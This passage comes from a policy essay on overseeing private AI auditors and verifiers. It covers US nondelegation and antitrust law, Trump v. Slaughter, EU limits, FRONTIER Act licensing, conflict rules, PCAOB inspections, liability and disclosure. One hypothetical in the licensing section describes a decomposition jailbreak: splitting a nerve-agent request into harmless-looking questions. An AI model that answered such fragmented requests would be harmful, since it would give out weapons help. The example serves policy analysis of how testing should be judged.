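A user-funded testing facility would face the least legal risk under the private nondelegation doctrine, because renting out secure computers isn't a government power. Amtrak was also a service company, and its role was challenged under the doctrine only after Congress had it help write standards that affected freight railroads.

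A private body in the United States would need some form of federal approval to safely copy NAV CANADA's power to set compulsory charges for airlines. The formula for the charges matters too. The horseracing authority based its charges partly on the prize money at each racetrack, and Churchill Downs, which hosts the Kentucky Derby, sued over a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court found the formula arbitrary, FBT Gibbons reports, and the authority now charges by the number of horses that start. A levy on computing would invite similar lawsuits from companies that use many chips for work unrelated to frontier models.

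### Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years Congress let the president dismiss the leaders of many agencies only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

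President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove subordinates who use it. He wrote that Congress may create agencies to help the president but "may not foist" them on the president, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately and preserved its independence, as *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports.

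This is why Thomas now looks for independence in a private board whose governors the president couldn't dismiss. The protection is limited, because a president can direct the supervisor, and the nondelegation cases require the supervisor to have the last word on rules and penalties. The White House could, for example, tell the Secretary of Commerce to reverse a favored developer's fine. But it would have to do so openly, after the private body had published its findings, and under Thomas's plan the supervisor would have to give reasons for changing a rule. An agency head whom the president could fire at any time might instead quietly drop the case before anyone outside knew about it.

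The reasoning in *Slaughter* could also apply to the private board. If the governors exercise the president's power, a court may ask why the president can't remove them. Supporters can answer that the governors only assist an agency that makes the decisions, but that answer makes it hard to claim that the board is free of presidential control. The more modest claim that the board slows political interference and makes it visible is easier to defend.

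### When rivals agree on safety

AI developers can also break the law by agreeing on safety rules among themselves, even without using government power. The Sherman Act bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most technical standards by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

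A safety motive doesn't excuse an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition serves the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. Under this precedent, AI developers who agreed to hold back their next models for three months would have trouble defending the agreement on safety grounds, even if their fears were sincere.

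Companies can also use standards to keep out a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their actions. Established AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a test that has little to do with danger and that models with downloadable weights can't pass.

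Cooperation can delay safety as well. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using their joint research on pollution controls to avoid competing to introduce those controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. Antitrust enforcement sometimes protects safety, so a blanket exemption for AI developers would be a mistake.

Developers run less legal risk if they design a test together, publish it and let each company decide when to release its models. They run much more risk if they agree on release dates or refuse to deal with a company that won't join. A company in doubt can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but a favorable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

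Public supervision can exempt a private body from antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to his firms without giving him a hearing. No agency could review that order. In 1975 the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were exempt because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Even a state body may need supervision to be exempt. In 2015 the Court let the FTC act against North Carolina's dental board for driving out cheaper teeth-whitening services, because practicing dentists controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise it. Close public supervision of a private AI regulator could therefore help it withstand challenges under both antitrust law and the nondelegation doctrine.

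Thomas wants Congress to write an explicit exemption for coordination on safety. An exemption limited to rules the supervisor had approved would fit these cases best. It would protect a shared requirement to test for cyberattacks, for instance, but not a side agreement about prices or which start-ups could buy computing power.

His voluntary forerunner would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. It would operate under the Defense Production Act, so it would need no new law. The act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under an agreement the president sponsors. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the same part of the act to let companies coordinate medical equipment supplies during the pandemic.

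The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. Cyberattacks and biological weapons could plausibly qualify, while bad advice to consumers probably couldn't. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An agreement lasts five years unless officials renew it. This route could produce common tests fairly quickly, but an agreement can't bind a developer that refuses to sign, so the most reckless company could stay out.

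### Limits in the European Union

The European Union's main precedent also came from a dispute among metal companies. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private Belgian bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

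The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities agency restrict short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in emergencies. The agency had to meet precise conditions before it could act. It is also a public body, so the ruling helps a private AI regulator less.

American courts mainly look at whether an agency can overrule the private body, while the European rule also limits how much judgment the body can exercise. A FINRA-style body that decided how much catastrophic risk was acceptable would thus be harder to justify legally in Europe, even with a strong supervisor. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission itself can fine the providers of general-purpose models and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the models on its behalf.

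## How the overseers are themselves held to account

A public agency that can overrule a private body's decisions can still miss its bad work, because when an auditor passes a dangerous model, there may be no dispute or appeal for the agency to review. The auditor may be incompetent and never find the fault, or it may be captured by its client and play down a fault it has found. These failures need different remedies, since a ban on owning a client's shares doesn't fix poor testing, and better training doesn't help an auditor that is afraid of losing its client.

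### Losing the license

The FRONTIER Act sets fines for developers that obstruct their verifiers, but none for verifiers that do bad work, so the main penalty a verifier faces is losing its license. The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license.

| Finding | Failure it mainly catches |
|---|---|
| The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Either |
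| The verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work | Either |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | Capture |
| Models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation | Either |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Incompetence |
| It breaks its other duties under the bill's verification section | Either |

To defend itself against the finding about failed models, a verifier must show that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, that the model failed because the developer didn't carry out that remedy, and that the verifier's own work wasn't deficient.

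Suppose a verifier reports that a model's precautions are adequate. Officials later order a second assessment, and another verifier gets the model to help make a nerve agent by splitting the request into harmless-looking questions, a method the first verifier never tried. If the Under Secretary finds that the model's risks outweighed its benefits, the first verifier loses its license, even though nobody has been hurt.

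Suppose the March report had described this weakness and recommended screening whole conversations instead of single questions, but the developer delayed the work until autumn. The verifier would keep its license if it could show that the screening would have been adequate. If the verifier had recommended only a sterner warning to users, and the developer had added one immediately, the defense would fail because the remedy was too weak.

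The defense gives a verifier good reason to put bad news in writing, even when it depends on the developer's fees. It also rewards excessive caution. A report with 300 recommendations might protect the verifier well but be of little use to the developer, so the regulations should probably require verifiers to rank their findings.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636*, a bill introduced in March 2026, has a blunter rule that would require the state to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. A verifier could protect itself by withdrawing its approval from a developer that ignored its corrections, and the state could let a verifier fix the problem before revoking its license. This rule is easier to apply because officials can observe harm, but it could punish a careful verifier for bad luck and would do nothing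 about a careless one whose clients' models had not yet caused such harm.

Fathom (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly because the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proves unreliable in practice. The software industry association BSA objected that California's SB 813 would designate auditors before their methods had matured. That is a fair concern about revoking licenses for obsolete methods, which officials may not be able to recognize, but it applies little to revoking them for lying or hiding a conflict of interest.

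SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the agency must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. The law doesn't mention verified models that later fail. The option of suspension is useful because verifiers are scarce, and an agency may hesitate to end a designation over a moderate mistake.

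### Rules on conflicts of interest

AB 1405, California's registration law, is meant to prevent bias before an audit begins. According to the text on CalMatters, an auditor may not audit a company with which it has a financial, business or other tie likely to impair the auditor's independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. Auditors also may not review their own work, so a firm that designs a developer's monitoring system can't audit that system later.

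An auditor can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working at the company in the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a developer's cyber tests until March 1, 2029, could not audit them until March 2030, but could audit a rival's tests immediately.

The rules on moving from an auditor to a developer are looser. People may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, but they may do so the day after they finish. A 2025 draft summarized by a California State Assembly committee would have made auditors wait 12 months. The final rule protects less against capture, because an auditor can be lenient in the hope of a job without mentioning it. The longer wait would also have had a drawback, because people who can test frontier models have few other employers.

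Only one of these rules addresses competence. It requires an audit team to have the knowledge and skills needed for its work, but the law sets no examination to check this. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules by following their own profession's standards, which are strict about independence but were not written for testing AI.

Some evaluators have written rules for themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as outside grants and investments from organizations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules are more specific than AB 1405's general test and therefore easier to check, but nobody outside Apollo can enforce them. The published norms also set no waiting period for staff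 who come from a developer or leave for one.

Apollo generally asks its clients for a market fee. METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it can't remove. Barnes, METR's founder, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading laboratories for staff. Long waiting periods would make hiring harder, so stricter protection against capture could leave an evaluator less competent.

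### Inspecting the inspectors

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly rely on auditors to obey them. Someone has to examine finished audits to find out whether they are any good. In American accounting, the PCAOB does this. It registers the firms that audit public companies and brokers, sets auditing standards, and inspects and disciplines the firms (SEC, 2026). The law limits accountants to two of the PCAOB's five board seats.

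The money comes from a compulsory levy on the audit firms' clients. In 2026 public companies are due to pay $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to the SEC (2026).

Inspectors visit audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years otherwise. They select some audits, often risky ones, read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work. The public report describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if it fixes the problems within 12 months. An inspector of AI verifiers could similarly read the verifiers' test records and rerun some of the tests.

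Some of the best evidence that these inspections help comes from countries that refused to allow them. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Such warnings annoy clients, so inspections seem to have made auditors more independent as well as more careful. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements after inspections began, presumably because they trusted the figures more.

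Neither study shows how many frauds the inspections prevented. In The Wall Street Journal's *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*, Nemit Shroff, an accounting professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credits the PCAOB with a major role in the general absence of large accounting failures since Enron. But Shroff belongs to a PCAOB advisory group, and Congress made many other reforms when it created the PCAOB.

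### How KPMG learned which audits would be inspected

In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. Sweet brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Over the next two years, other PCAOB employees who wanted jobs at KPMG passed on more of the PCAOB's inspection plans. KPMG staff went back over the audits due for inspection and improved the records before the inspectors arrived.

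The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. KPMG dismissed the people involved and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over the scheme and over cheating on internal training tests. A jury convicted a senior KPMG partner and a former PCAOB employee, but the courts threw out the convictions after an appeals court ruled in another case that a government agency's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws.

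An AI law could avoid that problem by making it an offense to leak an inspection plan. Inspectors could also wait until the last minute to choose which assessments to inspect, so there would be less to leak. They need conflict-of-interest rules too, because in this case they were the ones looking for jobs. Minnesota's bill would bar members of its licensing council from owning shares in AI companies, and from taking a job with an AI company or a verifier for a year after leaving.

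### Attempts to abolish the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year (Accounting Today, *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the SEC could do the work (Ho, *Chair Atkins*). Erica Williams, who then led the PCAOB, had warned in April that the change could delay inspections for years. The PCAOB's 480 inspectors averaged 22 years' experience. The board also worked in more than 50 jurisdictions, often under agreements that wouldn't pass automatically to the SEC (Accountancy Vanmorgen, *Amerikaanse accountancytoezichthouder laat zich niet zonder slag of stoot opheffen*, 2025).

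The PCAOB survived because of the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*). The SEC then used its own powers to change the PCAOB. In January 2026 it cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. It also appointed three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In March the SEC advertised for managers to lead its own group investigating auditors (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026).

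In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). But the PCAOB remains active, and in November it reorganized its enforcement staff into five units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

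Atkins defends the budget cut as good stewardship of a fee that works like a tax on companies, and he may be right. But a supervisor that wanted weaker audits could use the same powers over budgets and appointments without a vote in Congress, so close supervision can correct a captured overseer only if the supervisor isn't captured too.

### Lawsuits and immunity

People harmed by a bad audit might try to sue the auditor, but American law protects many private overseers. Courts generally treat self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA as immune from private claims for damages over their regulatory work, because these organizations do a job the government would otherwise do. The immunity doesn't cover their other activities. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), a federal appeals court denied FINRA's predecessor immunity from an investor's claim that its advertising had promoted shares in WorldCom,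 which collapsed in an accounting scandal.

The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, with one exception. Victims could sue over death or serious physical injury caused by a verifier's willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model attacked a power company and caused $3 billion in damage but no injuries, the company couldn't sue the verifier, even if the verifier had deliberately hidden the weakness that led to the attack. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office leaves out the immunity clause.

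Some protection from liability makes sense, because a verifier with 50 employees could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But this clause also protects verifiers from liability for ordinary carelessness, so lawsuits would do almost nothing to discourage incompetence. Congress could instead cap damages at a multiple of the verifier's fee and require insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to check the verifier's methods.

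SB 813 gives verifiers no such immunity. Minnesota's bill would instead protect developers, by creating a presumption that they aren't liable for a risk a licensed verifier had checked. An early version of SB 813 would have gone further and made certification a defense to liability, according to the drafts on CalMatters. If a state shielded developers while federal law shielded their verifiers, victims could have almost nobody to sue.

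### What the public can read

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may redact the public version of its verifier's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". It must describe and justify what it removes. The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is worrying, because those mechanisms are most of what a verifier examines.

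The Under Secretary must settle a dispute over redactions within 30 days and may read the full report in private. Only the Under Secretary, the attorney general and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme can start a dispute. Journalists, researchers and victims can't start one or obtain the government's copy through a freedom-of-information request.

A developer might, for example, black out everything about how its verifier tried to defeat its safeguards. Outside experts could not then tell whether the verifier had spent two days on this or two months. The regulations could prevent much of the problem by requiring every public report to give the hours worked, the kinds of tests used and any limits on access. An attacker would learn little from these details, but experts could use them to spot poor testing and to notice if a verifier always did the minimum for one client.

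An overseer can be strict without telling the public much. *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), by Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, found that companies learned less about audit firms' quality from PCAOB reports than from the profession's earlier peer reviews. Unlike the PCAOB's reports, the peer reviews gave an overall verdict and disclosed weaknesses in quality control. The PCAOB must also keep its investigations secret until they end. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, told a conference that audit firms drag out cases because of this secrecy.

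### Secrets and whistleblowers

Developers will show an evaluator more if they trust it to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain staff may see. Apollo gives every new project its strictest confidentiality level and requires a reason to relax it. These precautions reduce leaks, but they also leave fewer colleagues who could notice that someone has softened a finding. An evaluator could appoint one senior reviewer who sees everything and has no part in winning clients.

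A colleague who notices that an auditor has softened a report may be afraid to speak. AB 1405 bars auditors from retaliating against staff who report the auditor's own violations to the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the agency that keeps the register, and from using employment contracts to prevent such reports. These protections help against capture, because a softened report is hard to detect from outside. But they cover only breaches of the auditing law. An employee who learns that a client's model is dangerous would need protection from other laws if the auditor itself had followed every rule.

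The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. An auditor's employee could use this channel, but the bill's verification section doesn't protect that employee from being fired.

### Yearly reports to legislators

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would send Congress an anonymized report on safety incidents every year, starting by January 2028. Congress could read it alongside the Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the verifiers. If the incident reports showed failures rising while verifiers kept approving their clients' precautions, legislators would have reason to question those approvals.

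Minnesota's bill would require more of verifiers than SB 813 would. Their annual reports would cover combined assessment results, how well developers had corrected problems, and any significant risks the verifiers had noticed outside their licensed field. The state would publish redacted versions, so legislators could compare how often each verifier found problems, which may be the simplest way to spot a lenient one. But with so few frontier developers, combined results might cover a single client, and an unusually low number of problems could just mean that the client was careful. Such reports are more useful for detecting gradual capture than for detecting a single serious error.

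### When an overseer has to be replaced

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. More than 1,000 public companies had to find new auditors, mostly among the four large firms that remained. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, but prosecutors accepted $456 million and outside monitoring instead of putting it on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared being left with only three large firms.

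AI may start with only three verifiers, so officials could be reluctant to revoke a verifier's license. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for replacing a verifier that loses its license. The Under Secretary could set a deadline by regulation and require each verifier to keep a handover plan. The bill already requires developers and verifiers to keep full reports and supporting material for at least five years, so a successor would have records to work from.

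A single regulator would be much harder to replace. If Congress had abolished the PCAOB, the SEC could have continued the disciplinary work, which the two already shared. But the SEC would have had to take on inspections and standard-setting for the first time, and the fees that fund them would have ended, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated*. The SEC asked for $100 million more for the transition, Securities Lawyer 101 reports. By 2026 the SEC's staff had shrunk by 18%, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

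An AI supervisor would be better prepared for the failure of an oversight body if it regularly did some of the testing itself, and if the law let it collect that body's levy until a successor was ready. If there were several verifiers, the supervisor could use its power to order extra assessments so that a second verifier periodically examined each large developer. If the first verifier then lost its license, another would already know the developer's systems.
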